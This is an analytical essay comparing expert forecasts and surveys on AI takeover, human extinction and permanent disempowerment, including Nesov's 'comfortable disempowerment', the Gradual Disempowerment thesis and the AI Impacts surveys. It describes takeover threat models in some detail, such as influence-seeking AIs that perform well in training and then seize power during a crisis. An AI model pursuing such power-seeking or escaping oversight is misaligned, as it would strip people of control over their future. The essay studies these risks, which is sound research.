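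Levin's last argument concerns irrational AI. When current systems defy people, he says, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or malicious persona, and a superintelligence in that state might try to kill everyone even if doing so badly damaged its own interests. Greenblatt considered irrationality mainly as a reason an AI might neglect to save people. If Levin is right, it is also a reason an AI might want to kill them, and 4 percent could be too low.

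The argument about resistance is strongest if people notice the takeover while they can still fight. An AI that gathered power slowly, with human help, could leave people unable to resist long before the environment became dangerous. The airliner comparison is only a loose guide to how an AI would behave, because an AI, unlike a crash, can choose to stop killing once people are no longer a threat.

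Levin's overall forecast is as follows.

| Deaths caused by superintelligence | Probability |
|---|---|
| Everyone, or all but a tiny fraction who live in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| Between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| Less than 1% of people | 63% |

He puts expected fatalities given takeover at around 89 percent, well above Greenblatt's 50. He doesn't show the calculation, but the number follows if the top two rows are the takeovers and about half of all people die in the second:

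Expected fatalities given takeover = (29 + 4) ÷ 37 ≈ 89 percent

On this reading, no takeover kills fewer than 1 percent of people. If 29 of the 63 points in the bottom row were takeovers with almost no deaths, the same 33 points of expected deaths would be spread over 66 points of takeover probability, and expected fatalities would be 50 percent, which is Greenblatt's figure. The two men's estimates may therefore differ partly because they define a takeover differently.

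The top row also combines extinction with the survival of a few captives, and Greenblatt would not call humanity extinct while those captives or their descendants were alive. On the same reading, the probability of extinction given takeover could therefore be as high as 78 percent (29 ÷ 37) or much lower, and the probability of a takeover with survivors could be from 8 to 37 percent.

### From the conditional estimate to a forecast

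Greenblatt's notes do not give a probability of takeover. His colleague Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, supplied one in 2026, when a reader asked him how likely human extinction was in the next ten years. Shlegeris answered that an AI takeover in that time was about 35 percent likely, and that he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. He did not work out the split himself, but Greenblatt's ratio would imply

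P(takeover within ten years, then extinction) = 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 9 percent

P(takeover within ten years, with survivors) = 0.35 × 0.75 ≈ 26 percent

The chance that humanity is extinct within ten years must be lower than 9 percent, because Greenblatt allows 300 years for the last person to die. But a takeover that soon might involve weaker AI systems, which by Greenblatt's reasoning would have to kill more people to win.

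Greenblatt's gloomier figures suggest a 32 percent chance of extinction after a takeover, which would split the 35 percent into about 11 percent for extinction and 24 percent for takeover with survivors. His sceptical reader gave a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would have any motive for sparing people. At those odds, extinction would account for 30 points or more of the 35, and takeover with survivors for 5 at most.

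## Forecasts in which humans lose control without a violent takeover

Greenblatt and Shlegeris estimated what happens if AI systems take power illegitimately. Other forecasters think people may permanently lose control by handing work and decisions to AI. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, expects humanity to end up comfortable but permanently powerless. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who used to lead a team at Anthropic, is more pessimistic. He gives a 70 to 80 percent chance of "doom" by 2100, but has not said how much of that probability covers outcomes in which people die.

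### Nesov's baseline

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Nesov argues that if AI companies stay on their current course and soon build AGI, humanity will probably survive and live well on a tiny share of the reachable universe. By AGI he means AI that can keep developing technology, eventually including superintelligence, without human help.

He starts with the reasons humans treat other creatures badly. Species under threat today are usually costly to save, or their protection is hard to coordinate. Farm animals suffer because people profit from a process that hurts them. A superintelligence with mature technology would need nothing from people, so it would not profit from mistreating them. If its advantage were large enough, it would have nothing to fear from them either.

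Nesov relies on AI caring slightly about people, a possibility Greenblatt also considers. An AI might pick up this care from human writing or from partly successful alignment work. Nesov compares it to how people would probably feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which few would let die out if saving it were perfectly safe and took almost no resources. If the AI systems could also keep their own values and those of their descendants from drifting, this slight care would last indefinitely.

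Nesov expects the survivors to live well because a superintelligence could readily provide goods, services and good government. In the long run, its only limits are the available matter, the speed of light and the expansion of the universe. Once it had set aside some matter for humanity, arranging that matter well would take few additional resources. But the AI systems would also use matter for their own goals, and if they cared only slightly about humanity, they would not give up much of it.

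AIs could gain control without a war. Nesov suggests that the first AGIs may hesitate to build superintelligence because it might not share their values, just as it might not share ours. Influential groups of these AGIs might impose a long pause on more capable systems, while people kept giving the early AGIs more control over society. A pause would make it more likely that the eventual superintelligence shared the values of these early AGIs, which may resemble today's systems. One commenter thought a pause unlikely and expected any real AGI to push ahead, because it might not be as attached to its current values as many humans are to theirs. Nesov sees the main risk of mass death in the period of the early AGIs, when they would not yet be strong enough to disregard human resistance.

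### Why he calls it a severe loss

A civilisation starting from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies. If people had only one star, the matter around it would limit how much computation they could do, so none of them could ever grow to match the AI systems in charge. A small allotment would also limit how long people and their civilisation could last once the universe began to run out of resources, though Nesov is referring to a time long after the last stars have died.

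Nesov thinks humanity could avoid this by waiting. Even if it took another 1,000 years to build superintelligence safely, humanity might keep far more than AI systems would grant it within the next ten years. He estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one galaxy out of reach every few years, so humanity would lose a few hundred of the 4 billion galaxies it could reach. Some people object that another disaster might destroy humanity in the meantime. Nesov replies that nearly all such dangers on that timescale are man-made, and that a world capable of holding back AI for centuries could probably control those too. He accepts that a long delay is worse for people alive today, who might otherwise gain much longer lives from AI.

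Nesov has complained that people often treat comfortable disempowerment as the good outcome.

### Is slight care enough?

One reader called the scenario a fragile balance, because people would die out if the AI systems valued them a little less and would get a real share of power if the systems valued them a little more. In early 2026 another reader expected either extinction or something close to utopia. Nesov answered that AI systems are on course to resemble strange artificial humans, about as well aligned with humanity as humans are with each other. He did not expect such beings to give up even 1 percent of the universe just because people were here first.

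An AI's values may not have to be very finely balanced to produce roughly the future Nesov describes. If keeping people alive takes about a billionth of an AI's resources, as Greenblatt estimates, an AI willing to devote anywhere from a billionth to a hundredth of its resources to them could do so. The top of that range is ten million times the bottom. But a wide range doesn't make it likely that an AI's values will fall inside it, and nobody knows how training distributes those values.

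Another reader pointed to humanity's record with indigenous peoples and extinct species, and asked why AI systems trained on human data would behave any better. A third participant replied, much as Christiano has, that people spend a little on protecting other species. The reader agreed but added that humans would not get to choose what their existence was like. Nesov conceded that the small amount of resources needed to preserve humanity helps only up to a point, and that his argument fails if the AI systems in charge don't care about humanity at all.

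Another objection is that an impatient AI might strip the Earth for materials before it could upload anyone. Nesov replied that a stingy AI could skip the uploading and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, with AI systems playing the parts of humans in the first society. He acknowledged that this would kill everyone now alive, but it would preserve "the future of humanity", by which he means everything that develops out of present civilisation, so the futures he counts as survival could include this one.

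### Nesov's probabilities

In the comments on his essay, Nesov estimated about a 2 percent chance that humanity gets a significant part of the universe and a 20 percent chance of extinction. He gave perhaps another 1 percent to futures that distort human life in ways people would reject on reflection. That leaves 77 percent for comfortable disempowerment.

He gave two more sets of numbers in early 2026. In one, extinction has a probability of 15 to 30 percent, and about 90 percent of the remainder is permanent disempowerment:

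P(disempowerment with survivors) = 0.90 × (70 to 85 percent) ≈ 63 to 77 percent

In the other, he assumed that someone builds superintelligence soon. He then gave AI takeover a 95 percent probability, and put the chance that a takeover kills everyone at 10 to 30 percent:

P(takeover with survivors) = 0.95 × (70 to 90 percent) ≈ 67 to 86 percent

He puts the chance of extinction given takeover close to Greenblatt's 25 percent. His estimate for disempowerment with survivors is much higher than Greenblatt's because he thinks people are far more likely to lose control.

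### How people could lose influence to obedient AI

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Duvenaud and their co-authors, describes how humans could lose control without AI systems rebelling. Duvenaud went through the steps in an August 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He assumed that developers had largely solved alignment, so that each AI did what its operators wanted.

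In Duvenaud's forecast, people first lose their jobs. Although economists often argue that people will always be worth employing at some wage, he thinks the trouble of employing them could outweigh what they produce. Companies don't hire 12-year-olds, for example, however cheap they would be. Once machines are better surgeons, a hospital that lets a human operate will look reckless, even to people who would prefer human doctors. Competition then forces reluctant employers to replace their workers too.

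People who no longer work have less influence over the state. Duvenaud believes that Western governments have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries largely because they needed them. He cites an account that Prussia began educating its population in the 1700s because armies with muskets needed educated soldiers, and he thinks this process could reverse. Millions of unemployed people might become full-time activists who compete for larger state payments. Governments would have more reason to restrict protest and less to fear from strikes, and a state with a robot army would not need to persuade soldiers to obey.

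Cultural change could weaken people's wish to resist losing control. AI systems would produce more of what people read and watch, and increasingly exchange ideas with each other. When OpenAI tried to retire its model GPT-4o in 2025, users who had formed close relationships with it protested, and the company kept it available. Duvenaud takes this as an early sign that humans will campaign to give resources to AI systems, though he doesn't call it disempowerment, since people got what they wanted.

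His main reason for hope is that obedient AI could give people good advice. That might not be enough, because people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as he thinks happened before the First World War. Governments might also keep the fully loyal systems for themselves and give the public only restricted ones that would refuse to help organise effective opposition.

Duvenaud imagines that the early stages could be pleasant, with people living in luxury apartments, largely without power, while the machine economy keeps growing around them. The danger comes when land or energy grows scarce again. A family living on an acre might look "criminally decadent" to a society that could use the same resources to run millions of digital minds, and property taxes could be enough to push the family out. The host objected that people would surely have secured a permanent share of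 the Earth by then, since it would be trivial compared with the resources in space. Duvenaud asked who could make such a promise. He said a unified government might protect a forest for its monkeys, but a city that grows piecemeal always has somebody who wants the next plot of land.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a route on which people may survive for a long time, but they don't show that survival would last, and they give no probability. The conference version of their paper, *Position*, calls the risk "substantial", and one researcher quoted in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) calls it "a civilization-scale problem". A co-author went further in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), writing that it could be more likely than not that humanity is completely disempowered and goes extinct.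 That estimate covers both a sudden takeover and a gradual loss of control, and it combines disempowerment with extinction.

### What Duvenaud's 70 to 80 percent covers

Duvenaud uses "doom" to mean that by 2100 he could see that "almost everything that I value has been destroyed" and that the forces driving civilisation would not produce anything worthwhile. The published summary of the interview describes this as the destruction of "much of what humanity values", which sets a lower threshold and refers to humanity's values rather than his own.

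The host asked Duvenaud to divide his estimate between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but he gave only the total, 70 to 80 percent. He had just said that the future he considers most likely begins with gradual disempowerment and ends in failed alignment or some much faster takeover. An unknown and possibly large part of his estimate therefore covers takeovers, even though the interview was about losing control without one.

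Duvenaud gave no figure for death either. In his example of doom in which people are "not literally dead", someone has forced them to become poor digital copies that never run. Greenblatt would count that as death. Duvenaud also said he would almost call it doom if he, his family and most of humanity died, even if interesting beings replaced them. Based on what he has said, disempowerment with survivors could make up nearly all of his estimate or hardly any.

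It is also unclear whether Duvenaud's 70 to 80 percent includes the future Nesov expects. People who lived well on a small allotment would still have their families and many other things Duvenaud values, so he might not say that almost everything had been destroyed. Listing his estimate among forecasts of comfortable disempowerment would be a mistake.

His estimate also depends heavily on what he values. He said his p(doom) would be only 5 or 10 percent if he considered a future of flourishing competition good regardless of who took part in it. The remaining risk would be that a single stable ruler imposed mostly bad values. On his estimates, well over half of all futures are ones he calls doom but an admirer of open-ended competition might call a success. The lower figure does not mean that people are likely to survive, because the admirer would also accept some futures in which other beings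 had replaced humanity.

### Whether it could happen without misaligned AI

Tom Davidson replied to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that people would stop earning wages, but points out that some humans would still own the capital. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners. If they did earn wages, those wages might fall to subsistence because more AI systems would be easy to make, and governments could tax anything above that. Human owners would also remain the main customers for culture, so their tastes would still shape it.

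Duvenaud's best answer is the example of the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections but largely missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Those aristocrats fell behind other people, who could own factories. Humans could fall behind AI systems in the same way only if the systems gained property or stopped serving their owners. Duvenaud expects pressure to grant AI systems legal personhood to become very hard to resist, and much of the economic argument depends on whether he is right.

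Davidson finds it much more plausible that most people would lose influence while a small elite kept it than that everyone would lose it. He doubts that the heads of a few governments and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they all lost power, especially if truthful AI advisers were warning them. He guessed that humans all losing power even though alignment had been solved is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. By that ratio, someone who put those dangers at 30 percent would put this outcome at 3 percent.

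Rule by a human elite might leave everyone else just as powerless as rule by AI would, but it is a different outcome, and some estimates do not separate the two. One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* gave about 40 percent to something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy, and about 10 percent to a direct takeover by scheming AI. The 40 percent figure does not distinguish rule by AI from rule by humans.

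Davidson also thinks a slow process would give people time to understand it and respond. If they regained control, the loss would not have been permanent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies another assumption they share, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Duvenaud's own description gives some reason to doubt this assumption, because he expects mass unemployment to make politics much less stable.

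Davidson was less dismissive after trying to build the strongest version of the argument. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and AI systems that don't seek power but have some worthless aims. People who let these systems pursue such aims gain an advantage over their neighbours and then adopt beliefs that justify it, while cautious people become a shrinking minority. This scenario requires AI to stay somewhat misaligned, though Davidson thought millions of fast AI researchers might well fix the problem first.

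Greenblatt reaches a similar conclusion, though his estimate of takeover is higher. In early 2026 he put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover at around 40 percent. If that doesn't happen, he does not expect humans to lose power to AI systems, except to successors they have chosen. He thinks this is possible, but not likely enough to change how he talks about the risk. He had argued earlier that humans could keep power without a great deal of coordination, because selfishness would be enough. In his view, shareholders and politicians want to keep their power, can ask AI systems which arrangements would make them lose it, and will vote against those arrangements.

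A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* answered with an example of two competing groups. One tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, and the other gives the same order but insists that humans stay in charge. If only the stronger group survives, the first one wins, and its humans are no longer in charge. Greenblatt asked why only one group should survive. If both can, the second group may end up with a smaller share of the world but still control that share. The defender's case is therefore strongest where a small disadvantage is fatal, as it might be in a war.

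### Agreement on takeover, disagreement on disempowerment

Suppose two forecasters accept Greenblatt's 40 percent chance of takeover and his 25 percent chance of extinction if takeover happens. For simplicity, suppose also that everyone survives if humans lose control without a takeover. The first forecaster shares Greenblatt's confidence that humans would keep power if there were no takeover. The second thinks, like Nesov, that humans would probably lose power even then. The fourth row of the table uses invented percentages to represent these two views.

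| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 40% | 40% |
| Extinction through takeover (0.40 × 0.25) | 10% | 10% |
| Takeover with survivors (0.40 × 0.75) | 30% | 30% |
| Permanent loss of control, if there is no takeover | 5% | 70% |
| Permanent loss of control without takeover (0.60 × the row above) | 3% | 42% |
| Total disempowerment with survivors | 33% | 72% |

These two people would give identical answers to a survey that covered only takeover and extinction, even though the second thinks disempowerment with survivors is more than twice as likely as the first does.

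The gap also depends on how each of them defines a takeover. Greenblatt includes bloodless ones, such as an AI carefully capturing a government in ways its citizens would strongly oppose if they understood, but not power gained through trade. Nesov objected that AI systems far more capable than people could satisfy any rule about how they gained power. He would judge instead by whether individual humans end up with at least a star each, a modest demand by his standards, since a star for everyone now alive would take less than a tenth of the Milky Way. If the second forecaster counted every permanent loss of control to AI as a takeover, their estimate of takeover would rise from 40 to 82 percent without any change in what they expected to happen.

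## The 2020 survey of AI safety researchers on how an AI catastrophe would happen

Nesov and Duvenaud differ from Greenblatt on how people would lose control and how likely that is. In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent an online questionnaire to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, asking how they thought an AI catastrophe would happen. Some worked independently and others at organisations such as Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The researchers received 75 replies (56 percent) and published a summary as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021).

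Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate the probability that each of five scenarios, or something else, was the cause. Their answers are conditional probabilities, so a respondent who thought such a catastrophe almost impossible could still have assigned a 40 percent probability to war.

### The catastrophe that respondents had to assume

The questionnaire defined an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. According to the LessWrong version of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a catastrophe was "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. The definition explicitly included cases in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its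 potential. In some of those cases, humans might never lose power to AI.

One of the organisers later said that some respondents might have read "existential catastrophe" as "extinction" anyway, since people often skip the clarifications. Anyone who read it that way would have given too little weight to the scenarios with survivors.

Others thought the definition too broad. One reader imagined a scenario in which nobody has built AGI by 2050 and civilisation is then destroyed by a nuclear war that an aligned AGI would have prevented. Taken literally, the definition makes this a catastrophe due to AI. A respondent remembered being unsure whether to include such cases. The organisers replied that they had meant to include them and should have said so in the instructions. They guessed that most respondents had not thought of the problem and that it had probably not distorted the results much.

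Another reader complained that a single question now covered the dangers of both too much AI and too little. The organisers thought this was reasonable because in both cases humanity could have avoided the catastrophe by making different decisions about AI. They also wanted to know what respondents thought would go wrong, not what anyone should do about it. That answers the complaint for their purposes, but the combined question makes the survey harder to use for estimating disempowerment, because people who survive a war that AI might have prevented have not lost power to AI.

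### What each scenario implies about survival

| Scenario | What happens | Are people alive afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little that we value | Not stated |
| Part 2 of *What failure looks like* | Many AIs that accidentally learned to seek influence fail catastrophically once they are capable enough | Either extinct, or alive with no influence over the future |
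| Part 1 of *What failure looks like* | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about | Yes, but they have permanently lost some influence |
| War | AI makes a war between humans possible or worse, and the war causes the catastrophe | Not stated |
| Misuse | People cause the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI, other than in such a war | Not stated |

The first scenario takes its name from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The organisers later considered the label a mistake, because the book describes many scenarios and this is only the one most people remember. A future with very little that we value could have no people, or a few people in something like a zoo. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect everyone to die, could therefore have chosen this option, and so could someone who expected the AI to keep a small population alive.

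The next two scenarios come from Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In Part 1, he argues that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods. People can use it to learn how to persuade a voter, but not how to help that voter decide what is true. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so measurable goals take priority over those that are hard to measure. In this scenario, automated police systems reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and advisers manipulate investors into believing that their money is having an effect. For a while people notice such problems and correct them. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning, and the systems' combined pursuit of their simple goals impedes any large reform. People may be getting richer throughout, so they may never all agree that something has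 gone wrong.

This is the only one of the five scenarios that clearly describes survivors, though it does not guarantee survival. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020), written by one of the survey's organisers shortly after the survey, points out that AI systems do not directly kill everyone in Part 1, so it is an existential catastrophe only if humanity gets stuck in a worse world. It compares the scenario to the colonisation of New Zealand. Trade with the British at first made the Māori richer, and each tribe needed guns because its rivals had them, but by 1872 the British had a great deal of control over the country's future. The Māori survived, but their values were only one of many influences on that future.

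Clarke saw several ways such a world could turn out. People might slowly die out, much as some insects are doing now. They might be free of disease and ageing but spend their lives in addictive virtual realities, with no real freedom. Or they might live better than people do today, but with humanity using only 1 percent of the resources it could have had. Clarke thought Christiano had something like this last outcome in mind. Nesov expects a similar future, but thinks even 1 percent is too high.

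In the comments on his essay, Christiano said he thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for instance by training them to take actions that lead to videos people find acceptable. The videos would still look fine after humans had lost control. But he expected robots to take over soon afterwards, perhaps within about a year. He admitted that the essay was misleading about this, especially where it describes humanity spreading through the stars.

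The survey's organisers excluded from Part 1 any case in which "Superintelligence" or Part 2 also occurs, so a respondent who expected Christiano's sequence of events would have put its probability under Part 2. The answers for Part 1 should therefore cover only futures in which the partial loss of influence is not followed by a complete one.

Part 2 describes AI systems that seek influence for their own ends. Such systems would try to do well in training, since that is how they would come to be used and trusted, so developers might produce many of them without intending to. The systems would make themselves useful at first. But as people automated more of the economy, the government and the armed forces, they would reach a point where they could not recover if many systems failed at once. From then on, the systems would have more to gain by taking control than by cooperating. Christiano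 thought the takeover would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. He also described a bloodless version in which military leaders give an order and find that it is ignored.

Christiano does not say in his essay that humans die out in Part 2. He predicts "lots of obvious destruction", which he later called an understatement after another researcher, Carl Shulman, complained that readers were overlooking the robot armies. The survey's description covers outcomes from a bloodless takeover to extinction, so if a respondent gave Part 2 a probability of 30 percent, extinction could account for all of that or none of it.

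War and misuse also cover both outcomes, but the survivors would usually not be under the control of AI. A war could kill everyone or leave a ruined civilisation that never recovers. Misuse could mean a terrorist's engineered plague or a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent for ever. People under that dictatorship would be permanently disempowered, but by other humans.

### How respondents divided the probability

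The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five named scenarios and 20 percent for "other". Some respondents described what they meant by "other", and most of those scenarios had never been written up publicly.

These medians add up to between 70 and 82.5 percent, although the six options together cover every possible catastrophe. Medians don't have to add up to 100 percent, even when each respondent's answers do. For example, if three respondents each give 80 percent to a different one of three scenarios and 10 percent to each of the other two, the median for every scenario is 10 percent, and the medians add up to only 30 percent.

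For the same reason, one can't add the medians for "Superintelligence" and the two parts of Christiano's essay to get the probability that misaligned AI was the cause. Their sum is at most 37.5 percent. The organisers instead added each respondent's answers for these three scenarios and took the median of the totals, which was 50 percent. A typical respondent put about half of the probability on catastrophes that did not clearly involve AI systems taking control.

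Although the medians were similar, individual respondents did not find the scenarios equally likely. Nearly two thirds gave 10 percent or less to at least three of them, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5 to 20 percent, and the average distance from the mean was 13 percentage points. That is about half the maximum possible with six equally popular options, which is about 28 points and would occur if respondents split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option.

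Respondents also had little confidence in their estimates. The median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one would be about the odds of a fair die). Confidence was this low even though respondents were instructed not to estimate any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

### What the answers imply about survivors

The means are more useful here because they can be added. The mean for each named scenario was between 15 and 18 percent, and the mean for "other" was 25 percent. If respondents took the description of Part 1 at face value, they thought on average that at least 15 percent of AI catastrophes would leave people alive with less influence than before. The means for the three misaligned-AI scenarios add up to between 45 and 54 percent. If people survived in all three, respondents on average expected about half of AI catastrophes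 to leave survivors under some degree of AI control, plus any such cases in "other".

The true figure could be anywhere in that range, and the lower end may not describe permanent disempowerment. In Part 1 people lose "some" influence, whereas Carlsmith's definition requires nearly all of humanity to lose all of its power. A reader who uses his definition and excludes Part 1 cannot get a minimum from the survey, because the answers on the other two scenarios do not separate extinction from survival. The survey does show that most respondents took several AI failure scenarios seriously, at least one of which does not require anyone to die.

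The shares are also hard to turn into a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which draws on the unpublished full paper, gives about 10 percent as the respondents' median probability of an AI-related catastrophe, and about 5 percent for one within 50 years. Individual answers ranged from 0.1 to 100 percent. Multiplying the 10 percent by the roughly 15 percent share for Part 1 gives about 1.5 percent, but this may not match the probability respondents would give this outcome, because those who think catastrophe likely may favour different scenarios from those who don't. Suppose one respondent gives catastrophe 50 percent and Part 1 no share of it, while another gives catastrophe 2 percent and Part 1 a 40 percent share. Multiplying the two means gives 5.2 percent (0.26 × 0.20), but the mean of the two respondents' own probabilities for Part 1 is 0.4 percent.

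The same article describes the 10 percent as the probability that "unaligned AI will result in human extinction". This is wrong because respondents had estimated existential catastrophe, which includes futures with survivors, and had included war and misuse as well as misaligned AI. Their probability of extinction by misaligned AI must have been lower, perhaps much lower.

In 2023, a reader tried to use the survey to work out which kinds of research were most valuable. Clarke advised against this because respondents had been very uncertain and the scenarios overlapped. The overlap also complicates estimates of survival, because an AI that gains influence by serving easily measured goals and later seizes power could fit Part 1, Part 2 or even "Superintelligence", depending on when the scenario ends and how many systems take part.

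### Bensinger's survey of lost value

In May 2023, AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) listed only one other survey of AI safety and governance specialists. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, had run it in May 2021. He sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and received 44 replies. Both asked how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of a particular cause. The median answer was 20 percent (mean about 30) for too little technical research on AI safety, and 30 percent (mean about 40) for "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

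Bensinger deliberately avoided asking about extinction, and his wording covers any future in which people live on but lose most of what they might have achieved. That includes Nesov's comfortable disempowerment, and also some futures that hardly anyone would call a catastrophe. Respondents had different outcomes in mind when they answered the same two questions. One, who answered 20 percent to both, pointed out that a future could be far better than the present and still be drastically worse than the best one available, and tried to give an answer between that reading and one in which the world is destroyed. Another counted futures in which AI shapes people's preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfies them. A third, who answered 98 and 96 percent, wrote of "instant death".

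It is also unclear how large a loss counts as "drastic". Bensinger would have counted the loss of a tenth of the future's value. Other participants in the discussion preferred Ord's stricter standard, which requires the loss of most of humanity's potential. If people kept control of 60 percent of the accessible universe and AI systems took the rest, that would be a catastrophe by Bensinger's standard but not by Ord's.

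Bensinger's second median, 30 percent, is three times the overall median in the earlier survey, even though the earlier question also covered misuse and war. The difference probably comes partly from who replied. Five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked were at MIRI, and their median answer to the second question was 70 percent. In the earlier survey, only one of the 43 who named an employer worked there. But this can't fully explain the difference, because the median was still 26 percent among Bensinger's respondents who named an employer other than MIRI. The format may also have mattered. The earlier questionnaire offered a list of probabilities, with 14 options below 10 percent and only two above 90, which might have made low answers seem more normal. Bensinger asked for a number. He also suggested that knowing he considered the risk high might have influenced some people.

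Both surveys predate ChatGPT and the AI agents that companies now use, and a 2026 survey of existential risk specialists offers more recent views. Opinions were already changing in 2020, when 69 percent of the respondents to Clarke and his colleagues' survey said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since they began working on AI safety or governance. The organisers suggested that some of them might find the scenario as plausible as ever but now expect a different catastrophe to come first.

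## The AI Impacts question that joins extinction and disempowerment

Clarke and Bensinger surveyed people who work on AI safety and governance, who may have chosen that work because they already feared a catastrophe. AI Impacts surveys a much larger group, people who publish AI research of any kind. Since 2022 it has asked them how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer has been 5 or 10 percent, depending on the exact question. Many news outlets reported this as a 5 percent chance of extinction, although a respondent could answer 5 percent while expecting AI to leave people alive.

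### Why AI Impacts added the phrase

In the first survey, in 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues asked researchers to suppose that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to assign probabilities to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for "extremely bad" was 5 percent in both 2016 and 2022. Extinction was only an example, so some respondents might have been thinking of a lesser disaster, such as a long dictatorship that eventually fell.

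To check what respondents meant by "extremely bad", Grace added two questions in 2022 that asked specifically about human extinction or disempowerment. The median answers were 5 and 10 percent. From these results, Grace (2023) guessed in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that much of the probability on "extremely bad" was for disasters on the scale of extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she says the questions included disempowerment because her team was interested in futures that are "effectively the end of humanity", not only those in which everyone is dead. The new wording excluded lesser disasters but combined extinction with some futures in which people survive.

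The next survey, in 2023, cast some doubt on her guess. Nearly every respondent answered both the five-option question and the newly worded one. On average they gave 9 percent to "extremely bad" outcomes but about 17 percent to extinction or similar disempowerment, which one would expect to be only part of "extremely bad". The format may explain this, since people dividing 100 percent among five options may drift towards 20 percent for each, while people judging a single event may drift towards 50. Some respondents may also have classed disempowerment as "on balance bad" because people would survive it. And the five-option question concerned machines that outperform people at everything, whereas the newer wording covers any AI advance, including a narrower tool that helps someone design a virus.

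### Who answered in 2023

For the 2023 survey, Grace and her colleagues looked up everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found working email addresses for 18,459 of about 21,800 people. Of those they could reach, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15 percent. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people's views about risk would not affect whether they took part. The team offered everyone $50 after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate.

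Grace, Stewart and colleagues first released the results in January 2024 as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a revised version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in October 2025.

Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random. The general version is about "future AI advances" causing extinction or similar disempowerment. The control version is about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing those outcomes. The 100-year version adds "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

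| Version | Respondents, 2023 | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The text of the journal article describes the last column as the share who answered "greater than 10%", but the abstract and a chart in the appendix both define it as 10 percent or more. Only "10 percent or more" fits the control version, because if more than half of the respondents had answered above 10 percent, the median would also be above 10.

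The means are roughly two to three times the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. In the general version of the question, the middle half of the answers spans 19 percentage points, so the median of 5 percent does not represent a consensus.

In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to only half of the authors at two conferences, and 149 people answered the general version and 162 the control version. The means were 15.7 and 20.5 percent. The medians were 5 and 10 percent, the same as in 2023, even though ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner. In 2022 they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, and in 2023 by 2047.

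The 100-year version of the question was new in 2023. Its mean answer is nearly nine tenths of the mean for the general version, which has no deadline. If the two groups of respondents had similar views, they expected most of the risk to fall within a century.

### Why the narrower question got the higher answer

Any catastrophe that results from a failure to control AI also results from advances in AI, so the answer to the control version should be no higher than the answer to the general version. When announcing the 2022 results, Grace (2022) called the control version's median "weirdly more" than the general version's. Each respondent saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. With about 150 people in each group, the more worried researchers might have ended up by chance in the group that saw the control version.

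Chance is a much weaker explanation for the 2023 results, because the gap reappeared in far larger groups. The answers had a standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around the mean, of 23 points in the general version and 26 in the control version. The standard error of the difference between the two means is then

√(23² ÷ 1,321 + 26² ÷ 661) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

The actual difference is 3.2 points, about 2.7 times as large. Random assignment alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred surveys.

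The medians overstate the gap. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, so a small change in opinion can move the median from one to the other. In the general version, 47 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more, compared with 51 percent in the control version, and that difference was enough to double the median.

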